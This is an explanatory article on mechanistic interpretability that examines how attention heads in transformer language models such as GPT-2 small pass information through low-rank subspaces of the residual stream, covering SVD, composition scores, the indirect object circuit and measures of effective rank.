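# Low-rank communication channels between attention heads in transformer language models

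## What does it mean for attention heads to communicate?

A low-rank communication channel is a small set of directions through which one attention head in a transformer passes information to a later head. The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models, and attention heads are the parts that move information from one word of a text to another. A model has many heads, arranged in layers. They aren't connected directly, so they pass information through a vector of numbers that all of them share. Researchers want to know whether heads communicate through such low-rank channels, and whether the model's behaviour depends on them. The most detailed evidence comes from small models, especially OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

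### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters according to Hugging Face, starts with a list of 768 numbers for each token, called its embedding. It adds a second list that encodes the token's position and passes the result through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each token separately. A mask prevents information from moving from later tokens to earlier ones.

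The attention and feed-forward blocks each compute an update and add it to a token's vector rather than replacing it. After layer 5, for example, the vector is the original embedding plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every token has its own. At the end, the model multiplies the sum by one last matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is therefore the sum of one contribution per head, one per feed-forward block and one from the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this decomposition in full.

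A later component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights. Because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, we can isolate what a single earlier component added and measure how much of it gets through those weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later one's input weights "virtual weights", since they act like a direct connection between the two. They also point out that the stream's 768 coordinates have no special status, because the model behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. The natural unit of analysis is therefore the subspace, a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane through the origin.

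Before each block reads the stream, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. The neighbouring weights can absorb everything except the division. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so it preserves the vector's direction but weakens a signal whenever other components add large vectors to the same stream.

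### What one head does

An attention head determines which tokens to take information from and what information to take. It has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V) are each 64 × 768, and the output matrix (O) is 768 × 64.

At token *i*, the head multiplies that token's stream by Q to get a query of 64 numbers, and multiplies the stream of every token up to and including *i* by K to get a key for each. Each token's attention score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head also multiplies each of these tokens' streams by V to get a value of 64 numbers, and averages the values using the weights. It then multiplies the average by O, which brings it back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream of token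 *i*.

Q and K act here only through their product QᵀK, and O and V only through OV. The score between tokens *i* and *j*, before the division by 8, is xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ, where x is a token's stream. The head then moves (OV)xⱼ, multiplied by the attention weight, from token *j* to token *i*. So two 768 by 768 matrices describe the whole head. The QK matrix, QᵀK, scores how much one token attends to another, and the OV matrix determines what the head moves.

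A 768 × 768 matrix can have rank 768, meaning that it reads from and writes to 768 independent directions, but the OV and QK matrices have rank at most 64. In the OV matrix, V reduces the residual stream to 64 numbers, and O uses those numbers as weights on its 64 columns, so the output is always a mixture of the same 64 vectors. The reading side has the same limit. V takes 64 dot products with the stream, so it returns zero for any vector perpendicular to all 64 of its rows, and these vectors form a subspace of at least 704 dimensions. The same argument applies to the query and key sides of the QK matrix. The limit is also reflected in the parameter count, since the OV matrix has 589,824 entries but is computed from only 98,304 numbers.

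*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), whose experiments on GPT-2 small are central to this subject, uses the bound to narrow the search for channels. The paper also notes that this analysis is limited for many newer models, which encode position by rotating queries and keys (rotary embeddings) instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. The rotation comes between Q and K, so such a model has no single QK matrix per head to analyse.

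### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

The model's designers set the limit of 64 directions, but a trained head may not use all of them strongly. To investigate how many it does, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

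The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is about 6.7 times as long, and maps (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is about 2.2 times as long. The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so these directions and stretch factors give the matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes the matrix as a sum of two pieces, one for each input direction. The first has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

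Now throw away the second piece. What remains has rank one: it can only write along (1, 3), and it returns zero for anything along (1, −1). It is still a decent stand-in for the original, because the squared strengths are 45 and 5, so the first piece accounts for 90% of the total. (That total, 50, is also what you get by squaring the four entries of the original matrix and adding them up.)

In GPT-2 small, a head's OV or QK matrix splits the same way into at most 64 components with non-zero strength. Merullo and colleagues label each component by layer, head and component number, counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is component 2 of head 6 in layer 8. Each component reads one direction and writes one direction, so it is the smallest channel a head could have.

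### Three ways for one head to affect another

Suppose an earlier head A attends to a token with stream x and adds its output, (OV)ₐx, to the current token's stream. A later head B can receive this output through any of its three reading matrices, and Elhage and colleagues name each case after the matrix involved.

In value composition, or V-composition, head B moves information that head A wrote. The part of B's output that comes from A is (OV)ᵦ(OV)ₐx, scaled by the attention weights. If every direction that A writes is perpendicular to every direction that B's value matrix reads, this product is zero, and A has no direct effect on what B moves, no matter how large A's output is. Communication in this sense is overlap between one head's output directions and another's input directions. The composition score measures this overlap from the weights alone. Two heads in series also behave like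 a single new head. For example, if each attends one token back, the pair moves information from two tokens back.

In query and key composition, A's output enters B's query or key, respectively. This affects what B moves only by changing where B attends. The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. It finds "Dursley" because an earlier head, which always attends to the previous token, has written into the stream at "Dursley" that "Mr" came before it, and the induction head's key matrix reads this information.

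Elhage and colleagues worked this out in toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. They first reported that the only substantial composition in the two-layer model they analyzed was key composition with a single first-layer head. A later correction attributed the apparent lack of other composition partly to a software bug. The key composition result still held, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

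More broadly, they proposed treating the residual stream as a communication channel with limited room, in which layers send different information to different places by storing it in different subspaces. A head has 64 or 128 dimensions and the stream has hundreds or thousands, so two heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". What a head writes stays in its subspace until something deletes it. Neuroscientists call a comparable arrangement between areas of the cortex a communication subspace. In 2021, though, the proposal was mostly an inference from the architecture. The toy models showed that heads compose, but not how many dimensions each connection takes up in a real language model.

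### How much room there is

Any two attention heads in GPT-2 small can write to separate subspaces of the residual stream, but the stream is too small for all of them to do so at once. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, according to Hugging Face's configuration page, for a total of 144. At 64 output dimensions each, they would need 9,216 dimensions to have separate subspaces. The stream has 768, a twelfth of that, so the heads of a single layer would fill it. The feed-forward blocks add even more outputs. They typically have four neurons for every dimension of the stream, which would come to 36,864 across the 12 layers. Elhage and colleagues expected bandwidth to be "in very high demand" for this reason, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

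So heads must share the residual stream's dimensions, but this need not be a problem. Each head may use only a few of its 64 directions strongly, in which case the total needed is far below 9,216. It may also be useful for several heads to write the same signal, because a later head reads the sum. And since every token has its own stream, heads that write strongly at different tokens don't interfere with each other.

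However, sharing makes overlap harder to interpret. A random vector in a 768-dimensional space has on average 64/768, or about 8%, of its squared length inside any given 64-dimensional subspace. Even unrelated heads will therefore overlap somewhat, so some overlap isn't enough to show that there is a channel between two heads.

Separate subspaces do not necessarily imply separate heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors evolve independently. The models represented these factors in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, but the paper reports that different heads need not handle different factors, because the task constrains only the heads' total contribution. Several heads can therefore write to the same subspace, and one head can contribute to several subspaces.

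### The indirect object task

To test whether a channel matters, researchers need two heads that they already know communicate. Most researchers take such pairs from indirect object identification, a well-studied task. The model gets a text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It can do this by detecting which name occurs twice and outputting the other one.

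Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the heads of GPT-2 small that do this. Their main tool, path patching, replaces one head's output with the output it produces on the same sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement affects only the direct route from that head to a chosen receiver. If the model's preference for "Mary" then drops, that route contributes to the preference. They measured the preference as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 on unaltered sentences.

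Three groups of heads form the core of the circuit:

- **Duplicate-token heads** (0.1 and 3.0) act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **Inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the final "to". They attend mostly to the second "John" and bring the duplicate signal to the end of the sentence. This is value composition.
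- **Mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the final "to", where they attend to a name and copy it to the output. The inhibition heads' output enters their queries and steers them off "John", so they mostly copy "Mary". This is query composition.

Previous-token heads feed into a pair of induction heads through key composition, and the induction heads send the inhibition heads a second copy of the duplicate signal. The task therefore includes an example of each kind of composition.

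Wang and colleagues also tested what the inhibition heads write by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that the signal pointed to the wrong name, the wrong position, or both. Reversing the position alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Reversing the name alone lowered it only to 1.77. The signal is therefore mainly about position, that is, whether to avoid the first name or the second. A single direction would be enough to carry it, with positive values for one name and negative values for the other.

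The circuit is incomplete. The full version has 26 heads in seven classes and keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by an average. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the full model's entire logit difference. Removing all three mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward blocks largely unexamined, although the model fails the task without the blocks after the first layer.

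GPT-2 small's measured success rate depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% under a different scoring method, so the two figures are not comparable.

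## How low is the rank of a head's reading and writing?

The claim that attention is low-rank can mean three things. First, the architecture limits the rank of a head's QK and OV matrices, which can't exceed 64 in GPT-2 small. Second, training may produce matrices whose singular values, the strengths of their 64 components, fall off so steeply that a few components account for most of the matrix. Third, the queries, keys and outputs that real text produces may vary along only a few directions, even if the weights treat all 64 about equally.

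The architectural claim is true by construction, and trained heads reach the maximum rank it allows. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that all the query, key, value and output matrices of the heads in GPT-2 small have rank 64. But rank counts every direction with non-zero strength, however weak. To test the claims about training and text, researchers need a measure that gives less weight to weak directions.

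### Ways to count dimensions

One such measure is the participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, where the σ's are the singular values. It equals *n* when *n* directions are equally strong, and it approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. For example, a matrix whose squared singular values are 8, 1 and 1 has rank 3, but its participation ratio is (8 + 1 + 1)²/(8² + 1² + 1²) = 100/66, or about 1.5. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the measure for both weights and activations. For activations, it subtracts the mean first, so that each σ² is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions.

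Other researchers use other measures, and these disagree even on this tiny example:

| Measure | How it works | Result for 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Sum of σ² divided by the largest σ² | 1.25 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴ | 1.5 |
| 90% threshold | Components needed for 90% of Σσ² | 2 |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the σ's shares of their sum | 2.6 |
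| 99% threshold | Components needed for 99% of Σσ² | 3 |

The gap between stable rank and entropy effective rank can also widen as matrices get larger. In *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, Li and Yao (2026) studied attention matrices, which hold the attention weights after the softmax, with one row per token. They proved that, in an idealized model of masked attention, the stable rank grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, while the entropy effective rank grows at least as fast as the cube of that logarithm. Stable rank depends mostly on how dominant the top direction is, while a long tail of weak directions can greatly increase the entropy effective rank. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same measure on the same kind of matrix.

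### The trained weights

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) reports the broadest measurement of QK weights. Lee computed the singular values of every head's QK matrix in five models and counted how many of the largest ones make up 90% of the sum of their squares. The last column of the table gives the same count for attention scores on real text. All figures are medians across heads.

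| Model | Head dimension | QK matrix | Centred scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

Lee calls the QK spectrum flat in every model, which slightly overstates how even it is. If all components were equally strong, a head would need 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128, to reach 90% of the total, but Mistral-7B needs only 66 of 128. Still, none of these matrices appears to have only a handful of important components. In a typical GPT-2 small head, the strongest component holds 5% of the total and the top 20 hold 53%.

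Training may not explain the mild decay in GPT-2 small. The paper has no figure for untrained weights, but we can estimate one. If Q and K held independent random numbers, the squared singular values of QᵀK would still vary, with a variance of about 2 × 64/768, or one sixth, of their squared mean. That gives a participation ratio of about 55 and a 90% threshold of about 50 components, so GPT-2 small's median of 49 is roughly what an untrained head would have. In the other four models, the stream is wider relative to the head, so random weights would give an even flatter spectrum. Their lower counts therefore suggest that training concentrated their QK matrices somewhat.

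*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer transformer over 30,000 training steps. The number of singular values needed for 99% of the total fell slightly, from about 590 at the start to between 550 and 575. These matrices cover all the heads of a layer together, so the result doesn't show how far any single head's rank fell.

The QK figures for the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models need a further caveat, because these models use rotary embeddings and so have no single QK matrix per head. Lee's matrix leaves out the rotation, so strictly it describes only a token attending to itself. According to Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, this matters less than it might seem. The rotation happens after the head has reduced the stream to short query and key vectors, so it can't make the head read a direction that the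 query or key weights miss. It changes only how the head combines the directions it reads.

There is less evidence on OV matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports an effective rank for each head's value and output matrices in GPT-2 small, where 64 would mean that all the singular values are equal. The averages are fairly close to 64, but some heads fall noticeably lower, especially in the output matrix. The singular values of the product OV still have to be measured directly, because they also depend on how the directions of V and O line up. Suppose V and O each have two directions, with strengths 2 and 1. If the strong directions line up, OV has strengths 4 and 1, which is more uneven than either factor. If each matrix's strong direction lines up with the other's weak one, OV has strengths 2 and 2.

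Flat weights aren't universal either. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model with multi-head latent attention, in which each layer compresses the stream into a short list of numbers and all its heads compute their keys and values from that list. The compression matrix could have rank 128, but on average 58.8 singular values, or 46% of that maximum, accounted for 99% of its total squared strength. The matching figure for queries was 99 of 256, or 39%. By comparison, the median QK matrix in GPT-2 small needs 61 of 64 at the same threshold. All the heads in a layer share the compression matrices, though, so these figures don't measure the rank of a single head's reading.

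### Attention scores on real text

Running text through the weights gives a different result. Lee computes the attention score between every pair of tokens in a passage, so a 256-token passage gives a 256 × 256 matrix. In a model with 64-dimensional heads, this matrix has rank at most 64. Lee then subtracts each row's average to get the centred score matrix, because the softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row. This can raise the maximum rank to 65.

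Lee (2026) reports in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* that the top 20 singular values hold 98% of the variance in this matrix at 256 tokens, averaged over GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens. Keeping only the 20 largest scores in each row preserved 54% of the variance, so a few patterns spread across many tokens describe the scores better than a few large entries do. This comparison doesn't show whether training produced those patterns.

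The 98% also includes each token's scores for later tokens, which the model never uses because a token can't attend to later ones. Keeping them in the centred score matrix makes the algebra simpler. When Lee centred and decomposed only the unmasked scores, 20 components held 92%. Masking half the matrix raises its possible rank, so some drop was inevitable.

The two papers fit together once their objects are separate. The scores on a particular passage are compressible, and the QK weights that produce them are not. In GPT-2 small, 2 components hold 90% of the variance in the scores, while the weights need 49. The text passages came from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith, and the count varied by at most about one component between them. (The abstract of the second paper mentions 5,888 heads, but the heads of the five models it lists add up to 2,928. The larger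 number matches the 16 models in the paper on invariants.)

Lee concludes from this that any compression of the keys must adapt to each text, because no fixed projection can capture most of a flat QK matrix. The data don't establish this, since Lee counted the components on each passage but doesn't report whether they were the same ones each time. If all five passages varied along the same few directions, a fixed projection onto those directions would work well, no matter how flat the weights are. This matters for communication between heads because a model's weights don't change from one text to the next, so a channel they implement has to use the same directions every time.

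Sanyal and colleagues tested fixed projections directly. Their method scores each QK component by multiplying its strength by how much real tokens vary along it, measured as the geometric mean of the query-side and key-side variances. It then permanently deletes the lowest-scoring components. The score includes variance because a strong component can have no effect. If every token has the same value along the direction a component reads from keys, the component adds the same amount to every attention score in a row, and the softmax cancels it.

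Some layers tolerate this truncation very well. When the researchers tested RoBERTa-base on answering questions about a passage, they discarded more than half of the average head's components in the layers that their method had flagged, and lost 0.16 points of F1, an accuracy score out of 100. In Llama-2-7B, truncating layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.58. Truncating layers 4 to 7, which the method had not flagged, raised it to 8.11. This comparison rules out the possibility that these models can tolerate truncation in any layer. Some layers have directions that they hardly use on any text, and others have far fewer of them.

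The scoring rule can miss a component that affects attention, though. Suppose all queries have the same nonzero value along some component while the keys differ. The component then favours the same tokens for every query, and the softmax doesn't cancel this effect because the scores within a row differ. But the query-side variance is zero, so the method gives the component an importance of zero.

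Shared preferences of this kind may also partly explain why attention scores are low-dimensional. In one LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee plots, the passage's first token scores on average 6.1 above the row mean, while a token's score with itself is only about 1.5 above. A preference that all queries share is a rank-one pattern because it contributes the same numbers to every row of the score matrix. A head that mostly attends to the first token, whatever the text, would therefore have very low-dimensional scores. Subtracting row averages doesn't remove this pattern, and neither paper reports how much of the variance it accounts for.

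Nor does 90% of the variance guarantee 90% of the behaviour. Lee rebuilt the scores from their top 10 components, applied the softmax, and added up the absolute changes in each row of attention weights. The medians for the five models were between 0.31 and 0.46, which means that 16% to 23% of a token's attention moved to different tokens. In the worst rows about half of it or more moved. With 20 components the typical shift was 9% to 15%. The paper leaves open what such shifts do to the model's predictions. (How many directions lie behind a single attention decision is a separate question, which later sections take up.)

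### Queries, keys and outputs

The most extreme figures for the vectors themselves come from Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*. They measured the queries, keys and values in every layer of LLaMA 70B and found stable ranks of roughly 0.1% of the maximum for queries and keys and 0.5% for values. The paper calls these vectors "attention outputs", but a head computes them before it writes anything to the residual stream.

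Stable rank is the measure most sensitive to one dominant direction, and the paper's definition doesn't subtract the mean. Suppose every query in a 64-dimensional head is the sum of a fixed vector with squared length 9 and a random part with average squared length 1, spread evenly over all 64 dimensions. The stable rank of these queries is about 1.1. Subtracting the fixed vector, which is the same for every token, raises it to about 64. So a figure of 0.1% doesn't rule out queries that differ from one another in many dimensions.

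Ramasinghe and colleagues also have stronger evidence, from training. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters with keys and values constrained to small learned subspaces, and cut traffic between machines by over 95% without slowing convergence compared with uncompressed training. So a transformer can learn to work with low-dimensional keys and values, but an ordinary transformer, without this constraint, may not learn to do so.

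Attention's output to the residual stream is more relevant to communication, and its dimension is much higher. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million output vectors per measurement from models including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They subtracted the mean, excluded rare vectors of extreme length, and computed the entropy effective rank. This rank was about 60% of the stream's dimension for attention outputs, and about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the stream itself. In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, it was 515 for attention, 703 for the feed-forward block and 656 for the stream. In Pythia-160M, it was 434, 594 and 662, respectively.

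In most of these models, the stream varies along nearly all of its directions, so a low-rank stream is unlikely to explain the low rank of attention outputs. Something in the attention block must narrow the signal. Wang, Ge and colleagues traced much of the narrowing to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions that the heads' combined values still vary along. The pattern reversed in Qwen3-4B, where the stream's effective rank was 990 and that of attention outputs was 1,122, and in Qwen3-8B on computer code.

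They also tested how many dimensions the model needs. They deleted the attention output in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, then measured how much of the lost performance they could recover by restoring only the output's projection onto its strongest directions. The top 39.1% of directions recovered over 99% of the loss, while the feed-forward output needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The difference is clear, but the attention output's fixed subspace still has about 1,600 dimensions in this one layer. The measurement combines all the heads, so it doesn't show how many directions each one uses. The total could be the same if each head wrote strongly in every direction available to it but the heads shared some of those directions.

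### From low dimension to communication

A low effective dimension is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems, because uneven variance in the activations can make almost any readout low-dimensional. Suppose the residual stream of GPT-2 small had variance 700 along one direction and variance 1 along each of the other 767, and a head read 64 random perpendicular directions with equal strength. On average, a twelfth of the strong direction's squared length would lie inside the head's subspace, so the 64 numbers the head computes would have variance of about 59 along one direction and 1 along each of the other 63. Their participation ratio would be (59 + 63)²/(59² + 63), or about 4. The head would look specialized even though its weights have equal strength in all 64 directions and are unrelated to the data. Attention scores can exaggerate the effect further, since they multiply queries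 by keys, and both may contain the same strong direction.

An untrained model is the obvious control, but neither of Lee's papers reports score spectra for one. The paper on invariants does compare trained and untrained models on key length. Its central finding is that in all 16 trained models, the largest squared key length in a passage was typically only about 1.5 times the average, but it reports that randomly initialized models also give about 1.5. An attention matrix can also have a low stable rank without the head matching any content. If every score in a head is zero, each token averages everything up to and including itself. By the formulas in Li and Yao, the resulting attention matrix at 1,024 tokens has full rank but a stable rank of at most 7.5.

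Even when a low measured dimension is accurate, it describes only a single head or layer. Two rank-one heads still exchange nothing if one writes perpendicular to what the other reads. A real channel can also account for very little variance. The inhibition heads in the indirect object task need only one direction to mark which name to avoid, and that signal matters at one token of a particular kind of sentence. Averaged over 10 million tokens of ordinary text, such a direction might contribute so little variance that it would rank near the bottom on every measure in this section.

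## Can the channels between heads be found in the weights alone?

A channel between two heads is in the weights even when the model doesn't use it on a given text, so in principle researchers can look for channels without running the model.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score for this purpose. Let W₂ be the earlier head's OV matrix, and let W₁ be the matrix through which the later head reads. The score is

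‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries (or, equivalently, of its squared singular values). The product W₁W₂ contains the virtual weights between the two heads, so the numerator measures how much of the earlier head's output gets through. Dividing by the two norms removes the overall size of the matrices and keeps the score between 0 and 1. For value composition, W₁ is the later head's OV matrix. For key composition it is the QK matrix, and for query composition it is the QK matrix transposed, because queries enter from the other side.

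Suppose an earlier head writes along direction A with strength 3 and along a perpendicular direction B with strength 1, and a later head reads only B, with strength 1. The two heads' matrices have norms √10 and 1, and their product has norm 1, so the score is 1/√10, or 0.32. If the later head read only A, the score would be 3/√10, or 0.95. The heads share one direction in both cases, but the score is three times as high when that direction is A.

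Unrelated heads don't score zero, because even they overlap somewhat. In GPT-2 small, two randomly oriented heads would score about 0.036 (the square root of 1/768), whatever their singular values.

### Why whole heads give noisy scores

Merullo and colleagues first computed this score for whole heads in GPT-2 small, using pairs that path patching had already shown to communicate. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than arbitrary ones.

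The algebra explains part of the problem. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* expands the squared score into a sum over singular directions, each weighted in proportion to its squared strength. A head's squared score is therefore the average of the squared scores of its rank-one pieces, weighted by each piece's share of the head's total squared strength. In the example above, A has 90% of the total and scores 0, while B has 10% and scores 1, so the head's squared score is 0.1 and its score is 0.32.

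With 64 pieces the dilution is much worse. If the pieces are equally strong, and one scores 0.15 against a later head while the other 63 score at the random level of 0.036, the whole head scores 0.040. That would still stand out among pairs of random heads, whose scores would vary by only about 1%, but the scores of trained heads differ for many reasons unrelated to the channel.

Some of these reasons are quirks of the measure. In GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrix is large in layer 0 and shrinks with depth, while the norm of the OV matrix grows. Value-composition scores tend to fall as the denominator rises, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The scores also change substantially under a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights without changing the model's output, a bad sign for a measure of communication within the model. The Frobenius norm gives the typical length of a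 matrix's output only when the input varies equally in every direction. On real text, the residual stream varies more in some directions than in others, so a pair of heads can score highly because of directions that are rarely used.

### Scoring one piece at a time

To fix this, Merullo and colleagues propose scoring the pieces separately. They take a head known to write to a later head, split its OV matrix into 64 rank-one components with the SVD, compute the score with each component in place of W₂, and compare the 64 results. In the example, the component that writes A scores 0 and the component that writes B scores 1, which makes the channel obvious where the whole-head score had diluted it.

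A component's own strength cancels out of its score. If the component writes along a unit vector u, the score reduces to ‖W₁u‖/‖W₁‖, which measures how strongly the later head responds to u compared with everything else it reads. The score doesn't depend on what the component reads. The method can therefore pick out a weak component, but it can also give a high score to one that barely writes anything.

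The clearest result is for query composition between the inhibition heads and mover head 9.9. Component 8.6.2 scores 5 standard deviations above the average component of head 8.6, and well above the head as a whole. For comparison, the largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is usually between 2 and 3 standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads also each have a single component with a dominant score. The dominant component need not be the head's strongest. 8.6.2 is the third strongest in its head, and 7.9.6, the corresponding component of head 7.9, is the seventh, so keeping only the strongest component of each head would miss both.

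For value composition, Merullo and colleagues also split the later head into components. They scored each component of the duplicate-token head 3.0 against one component of the later head, 7.9.6. When both components have rank one, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far above the rest. They then ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates, and found that these two directions separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well.

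Component 7.9.6 can also serve as a starting point for finding the rest of the circuit. Merullo and colleagues scored earlier heads against what 7.9.6 reads, and later heads against what it writes. Many heads of the indirect object circuit stood out, whereas the same search with the whole of head 7.9 gave much noisier results. It is a little unclear how much of the circuit the search from 7.9.6 recovers. Merullo and colleagues describe it as almost the full circuit in the main text but as "a large chunk" in the appendix, and they judged the results by eye, without setting a threshold for a hit or reporting an error rate.

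The paper also studies Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Path patching found one inhibition head, 6.6, which communicates with a mover head, 9.5. Component 6.6.2 dominates the inhibition signal, and an induction head, 4.11, has a high value-composition score with it. Only the link between 4.11 and 6.6.2 is clearly a result about weights. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rule out a clean query-composition score, so the evidence for the link from 6.6.2 to 9.5 comes mainly from running the model.

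### From previous-token heads to induction heads

Merullo and colleagues did not find key composition in the weights. They tested the previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (unrelated to Pythia's 4.11) against the induction head 5.5, and no component of 4.11 stood out. This result needs an explanation, because the two heads belong to the known circuit. They then concentrated on query and value composition.

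This channel may not be low-rank. One direction is enough for an inhibition head's signal, but a previous-token head has to convey which of tens of thousands of tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. All of its components might then score somewhat above the random level, with no outliers. Alternatively, the channel may be low-rank but not line up with the singular vectors, in which case the SVD would spread it over several components.

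There is some evidence for the broad channel. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the whole 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the one that another head reads from, without weighting directions by strength. It finds the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other, then the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to those, and so on until it has 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and would average 5.3 for random subspaces in GPT-2 small.

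By this measure, several of the strongest key links in GPT-2 small run from previous-token heads to induction heads, and 4.11 is one of the senders. But only one of the 20 strongest value links joins two heads with known roles in the indirect object task, and it isn't the link from 3.0 to the inhibition heads. So the measure that gives high scores to broad overlap detects the key channel but misses the value channel, while the measure that gives high scores to narrow overlap detects the value channel but misses the key channel. We would expect this if the key channel has many dimensions and the value channel has two, since sharing two directions can add at most 2 to a score that goes up to 64. This doesn't prove it, though, because head 4.11 also overlaps strongly with the keys of many other later heads, so its overlap with induction heads is not very specific.

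The same paper tested how well each measure finds the annotated heads of the indirect object task. It ranked pairs of heads by score and checked whether the heads in the top pairs belonged to the circuit. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Model | Measure | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
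| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| BLOOM-560M | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 |

In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads count as correct, so a random ranking should get roughly 0.25. The whole-head composition score does no better than that for queries and values, which fits what Merullo and colleagues saw. It does better for keys, the one case where splitting the head didn't help. The two measures mostly give low scores to the same pairs (their rank correlations over all pairs are between 0.84 and 0.89), but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. Their rankings therefore differ on the pairs that a search for channels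 would pick out. One weakness of the test is that it counts any annotated head in a top pair as correct, whether or not the two heads communicate. It also leaves out the piecewise score, so it doesn't compare that score directly with the projection kernel.

Key composition may be easier to find when particular prompts are used as well as the weights. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier components that feed a given head in GPT-2 small. Among the components feeding the keys of induction heads, the top previous-token head had a median rank of 3 and appeared in 98% of the tracings.

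A score can also detect a specific mechanism instead of overlap in general. A software bug in the first study of a two-layer model produced such a score by accident. The intended product for key composition was QᵀK from the later head times OV from the earlier one, but the code in effect moved Qᵀ to the other end and computed K·OV·Qᵀ. This product is large only if the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes and the earlier head's values read the same directions as the later head's queries. An induction head needs both, because it compares the current token with the token that the previous-token head copied. The faulty score was therefore high for induction and low for most other composition.

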